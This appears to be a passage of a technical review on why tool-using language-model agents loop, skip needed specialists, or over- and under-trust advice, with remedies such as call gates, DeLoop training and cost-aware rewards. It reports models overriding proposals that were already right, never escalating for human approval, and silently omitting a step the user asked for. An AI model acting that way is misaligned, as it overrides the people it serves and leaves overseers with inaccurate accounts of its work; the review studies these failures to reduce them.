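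The wording of the record hardly matters. In a related test at points where the model had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line note of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. Summaries cause loops because they can leave out the call and its result.

Yet models also repeat calls whose exact text is still in their context. Qwen3-8B did this in 25.2% of runs with summaries. Adding a list of every action already tried did not reduce looping. The loop rate was 62.7% with the list, compared with 57.3% for ordinary summaries. Better records can prevent some loops, but only if the model uses them.

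A record can also leave out the fact that an action failed. Ding and colleagues studied PABU, a system that keeps its memory as a short text, in a simulated household. Failed retries made up 20% of its actions. They suggest that such a text tends to record that an action happened but not that it failed, or why. Their own system, which stores its memory as numbers inside the model, made no failed retries. It also had different training, so the form of the memory may not be the only reason.

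Training rewards provide another cause. If a model earns a reward only for right answers, extra calls cost it nothing. Zeng and colleagues write the condition for a worthwhile call as:

P(right with tool) − P(right without) > (λ / R) × extra cost

R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight on cost. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and even a call that raises the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth making. This happened in training, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8 when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

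Sometimes the cause seems arbitrary. Yin tested 48 versions of the door task on a model served as deepseek-flash. With no earlier conversation, the model made the pointless inspection in 14 of 48 sessions, including three in which it had already named the right key. It made none when the request followed a short exchange in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood". The model opened the door in every session, so measuring only task success would have shown no difference.

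Yin's main planned comparison, between the short exchange and a longer text about penguins, found no difference, with no inspections in either. The comparison with no conversation was a planned replication, and it passed its preset threshold in both batches. In a smaller follow-up, the order of the tools in the menu also seemed to matter. The model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. These results come from one model and one family of prompts in Chinese, but they suggest that a change unrelated to the task could shift a hub's rate of redundant calls.

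### Do loops cause failure?

Chen, Singh and colleagues found that runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six models they compared. When working from summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%.

A hard task can cause both loops and failure, so this does not prove that loops cause failure. A stuck model takes more steps, which gives it more chances to repeat itself, and it is also more likely to give a wrong answer. Loops rose from 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps to 43% of steps 16 to 20.

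Useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that return something new, are also linked to failure. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with a loop as in runs without one, and 2.00 times as high in runs with a useful repeat as in runs without one. A useful call has no obvious way to cause failure, so both kinds of repeat are probably signs of a long and difficult run.

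The most direct evidence comes from a program that refused repeated calls. It reduced the share of tasks with an executed loop from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. The test is imperfect because a refused call still uses one of the model's 30 turns. Two other changes, making the model's choice of words more random and penalising repeated words, each increased looping to about 65% but also raised success to about 29%, though each was tried in only one run.

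Loops may still cause some failures in larger models. After training against loops, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each solved about 7 percentage points more tasks. But the training changed other behaviour too, and 7 points is much less than the 36-point difference between 48% and 12%.

### Refusing repeated calls

The simplest remedy is a gate that compares each proposed call with the earlier ones. Chen, Singh and colleagues' version blocks a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. They compared this gate with DeLoop, their training method, on Qwen3-8B with summaries.

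| Version | Tasks where the model proposed a call it had already run | Tasks with an executed loop | Steps per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Gate | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop and gate | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The gate stopped most repeats from running, but the model kept proposing them. It still had to write out every refused call, so its token use rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900 per task. A gate is therefore useful when the tool is slow or costly, as ENWAR's slowest predictors are, but it doesn't reduce the model's own token use. Reminding the model that it was stuck did not help either. The loop rate with reminders was 58.7%.

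A gate that blocks too many calls can also do harm. If it blocks every exact repeat, it would return an old reading after the state had changed, so it must account for how long each result stays valid.

The way software refuses a call can also cause a session to fail. In another of Yin's tasks, the software accepted only one call per reply. In 12 of 48 sessions, the model asked for two inspections at once. The inspections would have been harmless, but the software rejected both and ended the session. Those 12 sessions failed, and the other 36 succeeded.

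### Training a model on its own loops

DeLoop changes the model instead of intercepting its calls. Chen, Singh and colleagues ran the model on practice tasks and used the formula to find loops. For each looping action (y⁻), they looked for the first later action in the same run that was neither a loop nor the same call (y⁺), and paired the two. In the server example, y⁻ is the repeated search and y⁺ is the step that marks the server as visited. This pairing requires no human labels or correct answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

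They then trained the model by direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer one response over another. For a history x, it minimises:

L = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an action, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻. The strength β was 0.05.

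The training logs show which of the two actions moved. The average log-probability of the better action fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The quantity inside σ was therefore:

0.05 × [(−51.1 + 44.0) − (−132.6 + 40.6)] ≈ 4.2

Almost all of the change came from making the repeated call less likely. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model chose the recorded better action about a fifth of the time, no more often than before. But it gave a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

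A model can avoid loops by making fewer calls. Chen, Singh and colleagues prove a limit for a model that cannot tell a new call from a repeat. If each call has at least a probability δ of being a loop, and the model averages at most ε loops per task, it can average at most ε/δ calls per task. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, that is two calls. Some of their training settings came close to this. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the model took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks, fewer than before training.

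The main version had a lower loop rate, 6.1%, and solved 25.9% of tasks in about a third as many steps. It also looped less at the same point in a run. Between steps 6 and 10, loops made up 4.1% of steps, down from 22.3%. Useful repeats also fell, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, but loops fell much more, from 24.9% to 2.5%.

Results on other tasks were mixed. A version with extra training data reduced the loop rate on a web research test from 22.4% to 1.2% without changing accuracy. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

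### Scoring each possible step

Another approach puts a small controller around the model to decide whether another step is worthwhile. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, give it five options: answer, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify or stop. It scores each option a in the current state s and picks the highest:

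U(a|s) = Gain − λ₁ × StepCost − λ₂ × Uncertainty − λ₃ × Redundancy

The language model estimates these quantities itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is 0.5 and a new search has a gain of 0.6, a step cost of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.2 and no redundancy. The search scores 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. A rewording of an earlier search, with a redundancy of 0.9 but otherwise the same values, scores −0.05. If answering scores 0.2, the controller would run the new search but answer rather than run the reworded one.

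An operator can look up which term led to each decision and adjust its weight. However, the controller did worse than an ordinary agent loop without one. On 200 questions that each required several facts, the ordinary loop scored an F1 of 0.266 and used 547 tokens per question, while the controller scored 0.236 and used 1,294.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting redundancy. When the controller compared the meaning of calls and not just their text, it used 10.6% fewer tokens at the same accuracy, and tool calls fell from 1.56 to 1.40 per question. Redundant calls barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43, so nearly all the calls it avoided were ones the researchers had not counted as redundant.

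The estimates may be the weak point. The model's estimate of gain had a correlation of only 0.15 with the accuracy of the final answer, and its estimate of uncertainty had almost none. If a hub can't recognize a pointless call, it may not be much better at giving that call a low score.

### Charging for calls during training

CARE-PO puts the cost of calls into the reward that trains the model. Before training, a judge model estimates how many calls each task needs, which becomes the task's budget B. It also lists the evidence that the model should find. The cost of a run is:

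u = (calls + exact repeats) / B + (1 − Cov)

Cov is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the tool results. Each repeated call counts twice, and missing evidence costs as much as extra calls. The reward is:

R = V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is 1 for a right answer. A wrong answer earns a small amount of partial credit in proportion to the evidence found. The tanh function keeps the bracket between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. With a budget of three calls and γ = 1, the rewards are:

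| Run | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls find all the evidence, right answer | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Three calls find all the evidence, right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four different calls, all the evidence, right answer | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| Three useful calls and one exact repeat, right answer | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| No calls, right answer from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No calls, wrong answer | 1.00 | 0 |

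An extra call lowers the score almost twice as much if it repeats an earlier one. A right answer without any calls scores no higher than a right answer after three, because the missing evidence already brings the maximum penalty. A wrong answer scores at most 0.45 and a right one at least 0.5, so the model can never raise its score by skipping calls if doing so makes its answer wrong.

The reward counts a call as a repeat if its tool and arguments match an earlier call's, regardless of the result. This suits research questions, because a web page rarely changes within a minute. In a system that polls a sensor, it would double the penalty for every useful update.

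Ye and colleagues also trained the model to respond to a tag in the prompt that specifies low or high effort, with γ = 1.5 for low and 0.67 for high. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 8.26 calls per question to 3.42 at low effort, while its accuracy barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. At high effort, it made 4.44 calls and its accuracy rose to 43.8%. At low effort, the 27-billion-parameter model halved its calls and its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

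### How a price can end all calls

Any penalty for calls gives a model a reason to skip some that it needs. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing and each call deducts 0.05. A call then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. If one of the orchard's pumps is out of service on one night in fifty, calling the pump monitor improves the plan only 2% of the time, so training with this penalty would teach the hub never to call it. Losing the blossom would be far worse than an ordinary wrong answer, but the reward does not reflect that unless the designers build in the difference.

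A small penalty for each call can work well on average. Zeng and colleagues took 0.05 off the reward for each call in a correct solution. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 calls per problem to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by about one point. They tested it only on mathematics problems, which a model can often solve without the tool.

At the extreme, the model stops calling tools altogether. Ye and colleagues reproduced an earlier method, OTC-PO, which scores each run against the shortest successful run in the same group. When they used it to train the 27-billion-parameter model, calls fell to 0.01 per run after step 300. In a longer training run, the model again stopped making calls, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not collapse.

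The training method makes the collapse hard to reverse. The model attempts the same question several times, and the method strengthens whatever the better-than-average attempts did. If one attempt happens to succeed with fewer calls, the others in its group score worse by comparison. Once no attempt makes any calls, the training has no examples of a call helping, so nothing pushes the model back towards making them.

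CARE-PO has two safeguards against this. The budget is fixed before training, so the standard does not tighten as the model's runs get shorter. Each group also includes a successful run from the training data that did use tools. If the model's own attempts mostly fail, that run scores above average, and training shifts the model back towards making calls. Late in training, no more than 2.2% of runs made no calls at any model size.

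Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, penalize extra tool calls less on harder questions. They forbid tools in at least 2 of every 16 attempts, so that the training includes evidence of what the model can do alone. They multiply the reward by d + (1 − d)ε, where d is the share of attempts that failed and ε falls below 1 as an attempt uses more calls than the shortest successful one. If ε is 0.8 and only 2 of 16 attempts fail, the multiplier is 0.825. If 14 fail, it is 0.975, so the model can explore a hard question with little loss of reward. On questions that required looking up facts, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 2.08 calls, compared with 2.87 under ordinary training, and its answers were more accurate.

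CARE-PO can remove necessary calls as well as wasted ones, even when it stops short of collapse. According to the judge's labels, 21% of the calls it removed from the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort were necessary. The model's accuracy on GAIA held up, but its accuracy fell at both effort levels on four sets of simpler questions, where there were fewer wasted calls to remove. On one of these sets, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

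## Disregarding the recommendation of a trained policy

A hub that calls each specialist exactly once can still go wrong by rejecting good advice. In the orchard, the upstream policy recommended starting the sprinklers at 1 a.m., but the hub chose 3 a.m. without giving a reason. Nazar and colleagues correct this failure during priming but don't report how often it occurred, so evidence of how often language models reject good advice, and how much harm this does, has to come from other systems.

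### Four cases, two visible outcomes

The hub may follow the policy's recommendation. It may override the recommendation because of information the policy could not have, such as a note that nobody can open the valves before three, or for a bad reason, such as that last week's plan also started at three. Or it may ignore the recommendation and pick a time by some rule of its own.

The final choice shows only whether the hub agreed with the policy. Both kinds of override end in disagreement, and a hub that ignores the recommendation can still agree with it by chance. In ENWAR 3.0's published scene, for example, the hub chose the camera-only blockage model, as the policy had recommended. But the hub also had information that the radar was degraded, which might have led it to the same choice without the recommendation.

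A tester can check whether the recommendation influences the hub's choice by changing only the recommendation. For example, the tester could give the hub the same scene forty times, twenty with a recommendation of 1 a.m. and twenty with midnight. If the hub picks similar times in both sets, the recommendation had little influence.

If the hub chooses 3 a.m. whatever the policy recommends, that alone does not prove that it ignored the recommendation. A sensible hub would make the same choice if the valves stay shut until then. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison with the stated reason removed from the scene.

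| Case | Does the choice follow a changed recommendation? | Does it do so once the reason is removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation | Yes | No reason to remove |
| Overrides because the valves are shut | No | Yes |
| Overrides because last week's plan started at three | No | Yes |
| Takes no account of the recommendation | No | No |

The good and bad overrides give the same results in both tests. To tell them apart, someone has to check the reason for the override against the facts, in this case whether the valves are shut and whether that rules out an earlier start.

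A log can help detect disregarded advice if the hub has to fetch that advice. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes work by Roh and Han, who found in tool-call logs that agents often answer without reading the passages they have retrieved. A rule that rejected such answers raised accuracy. A log would show less in ENWAR 3.0, because the recommendation is part of the hub's input whether or not it has any effect.

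### When an override pays

Overriding can improve on the policy only if the hub is good at picking out the policy's mistakes. Let p be the share of decisions in which the policy is right. Let a be the chance that the hub replaces a wrong recommendation with the right choice, and b the chance that it overrides a right one. The hub's accuracy is then:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The policy alone has an accuracy of p, so the hub does better only if (1 − p)a is greater than pb. Rearranged, the condition is:

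a / b > p / (1 − p)

ENWAR 3.0's policy made the optimal choice in 86.6% of simulated episodes, so it was right about 6.5 times as often as it was wrong (0.866/0.134). For overrides to increase the share of optimal choices, the chance of a correct override when the policy is wrong must be more than about 6.5 times the chance of an override when it is right.

Suppose the hub makes 1,000 decisions and overrides one recommendation in ten, regardless of whether the recommendation is right. Suppose also, generously, that whenever it overrides a wrong recommendation, it picks the right choice. It would then fix about 13 of the policy's 134 mistakes and replace about 87 of its 866 right recommendations with wrong ones, so accuracy would fall from 86.6% to 79.3%. If it instead picked replacements at random from the other 224 pairs of models, it would fix almost none of the mistakes, and accuracy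 would fall to 77.9%.

A hub that fixed half of the policy's mistakes would gain 67 correct decisions. It would do worse than the policy alone only if it also replaced more than 67 of the 866 right recommendations (7.7%) with wrong decisions.

The calculation assumes one best choice in each state, so every override of a right recommendation does harm. If several choices are equally good, as they probably are in ENWAR 3.0, some of these overrides do no harm, and b should count only the harmful ones. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each of the policy's mistakes did five times as much harm as one the hub introduced, the required ratio would fall from 6.5 to 1.3.

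The required ratio also depends on the conditions. ENWAR 3.0's policy probably made no mistakes for a hub to fix when the sensors were healthy, but it was right only about 73% of the time when they were degraded.

| Share of decisions in which the policy is right | Ratio a/b needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 73% (ENWAR 3.0, degraded sensors, estimated) | 2.7 |
| 86.6% (ENWAR 3.0, all episodes) | 6.5 |
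| 95% | 19.0 |

A hub should therefore override the policy only in conditions where the policy does badly. The policy could do even worse in conditions its training didn't cover, where even a mediocre hub might do better.

### A language model overruling a learned policy

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this directly in *When to ASK*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy on FrozenLake, a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They consulted a language model only when the policy was uncertain about its next move.

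Uncertainty was measured by running the policy 100 times at each step with random parts of its network switched off. The uncertainty score rose if the runs disagreed with each other, or if their average was spread over several moves. When the score exceeded a set threshold, a Qwen model received a description of the nearby tiles, along with the policy's move, which was labelled as an autopilot's suggestion. The agent then made whichever move the model chose.

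One test used maps of the same size as in training, but with the holes in different places. In another, the policy trained on 8×8 maps ran on smaller ones. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so an average reward of 0.79 means it reached the goal in about 79 of 100 episodes.

| Language model | Override rate, familiar size (8×8) | Reward | Override rate, unfamiliar size (7×7) | Reward |
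|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | – | 0.79 | – | 0.00 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.13% | 0.79 | 99.95% | 0.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.00% | 0.79 | 29.14% | 0.10 |
| 3 billion | 6.63% | 0.71 | 44.23% | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 2.88% | 0.79 | 51.57% | 0.00 |
| 14 billion | 3.20% | 0.77 | 50.51% | 0.00 |
| 32 billion | 0.00% | 0.79 | 53.36% | 0.58 |
| 72 billion | 0.54% | 0.79 | 50.88% | 0.68 |

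On the familiar size, no model improved on the policy, and most of those that matched it rarely overrode it. The 3-billion-parameter model overrode it most and did worst, although a gap of eight episodes in 100 could be partly luck. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each model, and the mid-size models needed a high one to filter out unreliable advice.

On the unfamiliar size, the policy never reached the goal, so overriding it could not turn a success into a failure. The two largest models did well, and both reached a reward of 0.95 on 4×4 maps. But the 14-billion-parameter model overrode the policy about as often as the 72-billion one and never reached the goal, so the override rate alone is not enough to judge whether the overrides are any good.

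It is also unclear how much the policy contributed to these successes. On the smaller maps, the policy's uncertainty was above the threshold at every step, so the language model chose every move. Monteiro and colleagues point out that language models mostly failed when navigating alone, but they tested this on maps of 6×6 and larger. They could settle the question by giving the 72-billion-parameter model a random suggestion, or none, and seeing whether its reward fell.

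The experiment also differs from a hub's task because the model chose moves rather than specialists. Its prompt forbade explanations, so nobody could sort its overrides by reason. No one seems to have published how often a hub overrides a learned policy that recommends specialists.

### Replacing proposals that were already right

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured more directly how often language models turn right decisions into wrong ones, although the proposals came from the experiment rather than a trained policy. In one set of tasks, a language model reviewed a proposed choice among seven options that affected seven imaginary people. The right choice was the one that best suited the whole group among those acceptable to one protected person.

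When the proposal was already right, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each replaced it with a worse option in 85 of 96 tasks, so b, the share of right proposals made worse, is about 0.885. Even if a reviewer with this b fixed every wrong proposal (a = 1), a/b would be only 1.1, far below the 6.5 needed to avoid lowering the accuracy of a policy that is right 86.6% of the time. The reviewer would reduce that policy's accuracy to about 23%.

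The rate varied with the task. In another set of tasks about choosing public projects within a budget, Qwen spoiled 59.4% of the right proposals and Mistral spoiled 40.6%.

The prompt may have contributed to the problem because it always asked for a recommendation, although the reviewer could repeat the original proposal. Ali then explicitly let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that failed the protected person. Mistral still replaced all 48 correct proposals.

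Ali ran these small models in compressed form on a single computer, with Qwen's step-by-step thinking switched off. Larger models may be much better reviewers. But the results show that a model allowed to leave a proposal alone may still change it, and that a small revision of the prompt can make a model change too little instead of too much.

### Trusting tools too much

Most studies of how language models weigh a specialist's output use ordinary tools rather than learned policies. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tool results altered only in the part that mattered for the answer. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor for the current one. They also put false claims into summaries by another language model and changed the numbers returned by a code-running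 tool.

| Tool | Altered result appeared in the final answer | The same, for questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column is the better measure of misplaced trust, because these models had already shown that they could answer correctly. A model that does not know the answer has good reason to rely on a search. Yang and colleagues call this column the override rate, but they mean that the tool's result displaces the model's answer, not that the model overrides the tool.

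Even when search results gave an absurd, unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time. On a subset of the search questions, four larger commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) each adopted a plausible wrong answer about half the time.

Some models' written reasoning contained doubts about a tool's wrong result, and sometimes the right answer, but the final reply still gave the wrong one and rarely included a warning. Instructing the models to verify results made this less common with all three tools and reduced accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. Labeling a source as having low reliability also helped with web search.

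The damage was smaller in a test of agents that answer questions about images. *ToolGate* (2026) compared each agent's answers just before and after a tool call. When the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

### Trusting tools too little

Other models make the opposite mistake of rejecting a tool's correct result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python code. In one example, the code gave the right answer, 17, but the model chose its own answer, 18.

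They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the code's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Cases like the one with 17 and 18, where the code's output was right and the model ignored it, made up at least 15% of the errors for every model on every set of problems.

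That figure is a share of errors, not the chance that a model will reject a correct result, so it cannot be used as b in the break-even formula. It also does not contradict Yang and colleagues, who used different models and deliberately altered the tools' results. A model can accept too many wrong results and also reject too many correct ones. The formula depends on how well the model tells them apart, and a general instruction to trust tools more, or less, would not improve that.

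Xu and colleagues try to make this distinction with a numerical score. They multiply together the model's highest probability at each step of writing the code, then take the nth root, where n is the number of steps. Two steps at 0.9 and 0.4 would give √0.36, or 0.6. If the score is above a threshold, the software prompts the model to accept the result. If it is below, the software prompts the model to reconsider its reasoning and the code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in the eight models tested.

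The method relies on the model having written the code itself, but a hub does not write the policy's recommendation. The hub's confidence in its own words would therefore be weak evidence of whether the policy is right. The policy's own uncertainty, as in the FrozenLake experiment, would be a closer match.

### Advice from an algorithm or from a person

A hub's trust may also depend on how the prompt describes the adviser. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested this on eight models in 2024. When asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100, all eight gave human experts higher average ratings than algorithms, by 5 to 31 points.

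When the models had to choose, however, they favored the algorithm. The researchers showed each model ten past predictions by a person and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on which would get the next prediction right. The algorithm was the better predictor half the time, but in the task about student performance, the models bet on it 69.9% of the time.

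Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The average gap in ratings had almost disappeared, and the models bet on the better predictor more often, with only borderline signs of a preference for algorithms. The older results therefore do not reliably indicate how current hubs behave. The newer results suggest that a hub might make better use of a recommendation if its prompt included the policy's record in similar conditions.

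### Free advice or a binding recommendation

Designers can decide in advance what happens when the hub and the policy disagree. If the recommendation is only advice, the hub can act on facts the policy never receives, and it can take over when the policy fails altogether, as on the smaller FrozenLake maps. But the hub can also make good decisions worse, as Ali's reviewers did.

A binding recommendation prevents the hub from overriding the policy. It is also fast, since ENWAR 3.0's policy runs in 2 ms, while the hub can take more than 200 ms to issue its calls. In familiar conditions, the policy is nearly always right, so letting the hub override it would gain little.

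A policy may be wrong in conditions it was not trained on, and if its recommendation is binding, nothing can correct it. Suppose a new glass building beside ENWAR 3.0's road creates confusing reflections. Every sensor still works, so all four flags read healthy and the policy recommends the same models as before. An engineer's note about the building could alert the hub to the problem, but the hub could not override the recommendation.

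A compromise is to require the hub to follow the policy's recommendation only when the policy is confident, as Monteiro and colleagues do. This works if strange conditions make the policy uncertain. ENWAR 3.0's policy has only 16 possible inputs, and training probably covered all of them. Its confidence would not fall near the glass building, because its inputs would look ordinary.

### Overrides that need evidence or approval

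Another option is to require a logged reason for every override. The log allows later review, but requiring a reason is a weak barrier on its own because a language model can always write one. Ali tested a stricter rule. The reviewer could replace a proposal only by filling in a record showing that the proposal broke the rule protecting one person (or the equivalent limits in the budget tasks) and that the replacement did not. Ordinary code checked the record against the data.

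This gate preserved every correct proposal and nearly all the repairs of rule-breaking ones, but it also stopped the reviewer from improving proposals that followed the rules but were not the best. In the tasks about seven people, this made little difference, because the reviewers had found the best option in only 2 and 6 of 96 such cases. In the budget tasks, it lowered the success rate in such cases by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

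Whether the gate pays therefore depends on how often the proposals are right. If g is the gain on right proposals and c is the cost on those that could be better, then among proposals within the rules, the gate wins when the share of right ones exceeds:

c / (g + c)

For Mistral in the budget tasks, this threshold is 87.5/(40.6 + 87.5), or 68.3%. It is 46.2% for Qwen in the same tasks and below 7% for both models in the other set. A policy that was right 86.6% of the time would exceed all four thresholds, so the gate would do better than free review.

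The gate might not do much better than having no reviewer. Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the tasks about seven people, and few of these proposals were the best choice. With the gate, Qwen's review then fixed one choice and spoiled none, while its free review fixed two and spoiled seven. Mistral's review neither fixed nor spoiled any choices with the gate, while its free review fixed six and spoiled four.

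A gate can accept only reasons that its code can check. In the orchard, it could accept the closed valves as a reason only if the software had a record of when they can open. A person would have to judge a note written in ordinary language. The grower could do this at 9:06 p.m., with hours to spare, but nobody could approve a radio beam within 300 ms.

Human approval also depends on the hub asking for it. In Ali's test with the option to escalate, neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. Training may help. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which used simulated tasks with tools, an agent learned when to ask and an overseer learned when to check. After training, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky situations in all ten runs, and the overseer checked in at least 98%. These rates do not show how well a busy person would judge the requests.

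### Letting the policy act

The roles can also be reversed, so that the language model sets subgoals and the policy chooses each action. This suits tasks where the language model can make a sensible plan but is too slow or imprecise to carry it out. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes such a system. For a room with a locked door, the subgoals might be to pick up the key, unlock the door and go to the goal.

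The language model also scores how close the policy is to completing its current subgoal. Its scores could be wrong, so the researchers reward only changes in the score. If Φ(s, g) is the score in state s for subgoal g, and s′ is the next state, the extra reward is:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run with one subgoal, each score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting score remains, and it is the same for every policy. Bad scores can therefore slow learning, but they cannot change which policy is best.

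The printed formula does not guarantee this when the subgoal changes. Suppose picking up the key raises that subgoal's score to 1, and the next subgoal's score starts at 0. The next step then subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the policy keeps a bonus for completing the first subgoal. This bonus could make a useless subgoal from the language model worth pursuing. Using the new subgoal in the first term of F would restore the cancellation.

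The researchers tried the subgoals, without the extra reward, in a small simulated room with a key and a door. The policy succeeded in 28.1% of episodes on its own and 9.3% with subgoals from Qwen2.5-14B. Each version had only three short training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. But the language model's plans had no useful effect, because the system never moved past the first subgoal. The model wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall", while the program that checked whether a subgoal was complete looked for phrases such as "pick up".

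The same researchers report a 93% success rate for a similar design in *Hybrid LLM-Augmented RL Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks* (2026). However, they introduce the table containing this figure as "realistic values inspired by benchmarks", so the figure is not evidence that the design works.

A language model can also guide the policy only during training. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model advised a policy for defending a simulated computer network and was then removed. The policy reached a good level about 4,500 episodes sooner than one trained without advice. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) turns the language model's advice into fixed rules, which avoids a query at every step but works poorly with camera images or robots with many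 joints. Once the policy acts alone, the language model can't override it, but also can't inform it of temporary conditions such as closed valves.

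## Leaving out a specialist without a valid reason

A hub can follow its policy's recommendation, repeat no calls and still fail to consult a specialist it needs, such as the pump monitor in the orchard. ENWAR 3.0 reports no count of such omissions. The most detailed evidence comes from a welding study that researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors published in November 2026.

### Four conditions

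An omission is unjustified only if the task needed the call, the specialist was available, the hub did not call it, and the hub had no valid reason to leave it out. The pump monitor meets all four conditions, but similar cases can fail one of them:

| Situation | Unjustified? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ENWAR 3.0's hub leaves out a radar that is 42.1% degraded | No | The fault is a valid reason |
| The grower asks whether any night this week will freeze, Monday's forecast is below zero, and the hub stops there | No | Monday settles the answer, so the task needs no more forecasts |
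| The pump monitor is offline | No | The hub could not have used it |
| The hub reaches its limit on calls after making only useful ones | No | The limit is a valid reason |
| The hub reaches its limit after repeating one call ten times | Yes | It had enough calls and wasted them |
| The hub skips the monitor because both pumps worked yesterday | Yes | A pump can fail overnight |

A model that has a valid reason for not making a call should still tell the user what it left out. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a simulated car from which the testers had removed the tool for filling the tank. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to add fuel and start the engine, it started the engine without telling the user that it couldn't add fuel.

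It can be unclear whether a specialist was available. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested models under disruptions such as apparent timeouts. The most common failure was a reply with no usable tool call, such as one telling the user to try again later. A timeout may be temporary, so giving up without retrying is hard to justify, although the user at least learns that something is missing.

The surrounding software can also cause an omission. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts a step as omitted if the model was entitled to carry it out but no valid execution followed. The model is at fault only if a gate had cleared the step and the model then declined it or entered a wrong code. In other cases, the gate blocked the step by mistake, for example because it was still waiting for an earlier step that someone had cancelled.

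### Why an omission is harder to see than a repeat

A repeated call leaves two matching entries in the trace, so a program can find it by comparing the trace with itself. An omission leaves no entry at all. To find it, the program needs a separate list of the calls that the task required:

missing calls = required calls − calls in the trace

In the orchard example, the model must call the forecaster, the bud classifier and the pump monitor. In the trace, it calls the forecaster twice and the classifier once, but never calls the pump monitor.

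Rules that only forbid actions do not provide such a list. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates company manuals into logical formulas about traces. One travel rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance. An agent that makes no calls obeys this rule, and so does one that checks the distance and stops. The researchers therefore add obligations, such as making a successful booking before the agent finishes. They use the term "open duty" for an obligation the agent has not yet met.

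Each duty also has to specify what it applies to. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not cover a trip from Toronto to Montreal, although both checks use the same tool. A list of tool names alone would not show that the second check is also needed.

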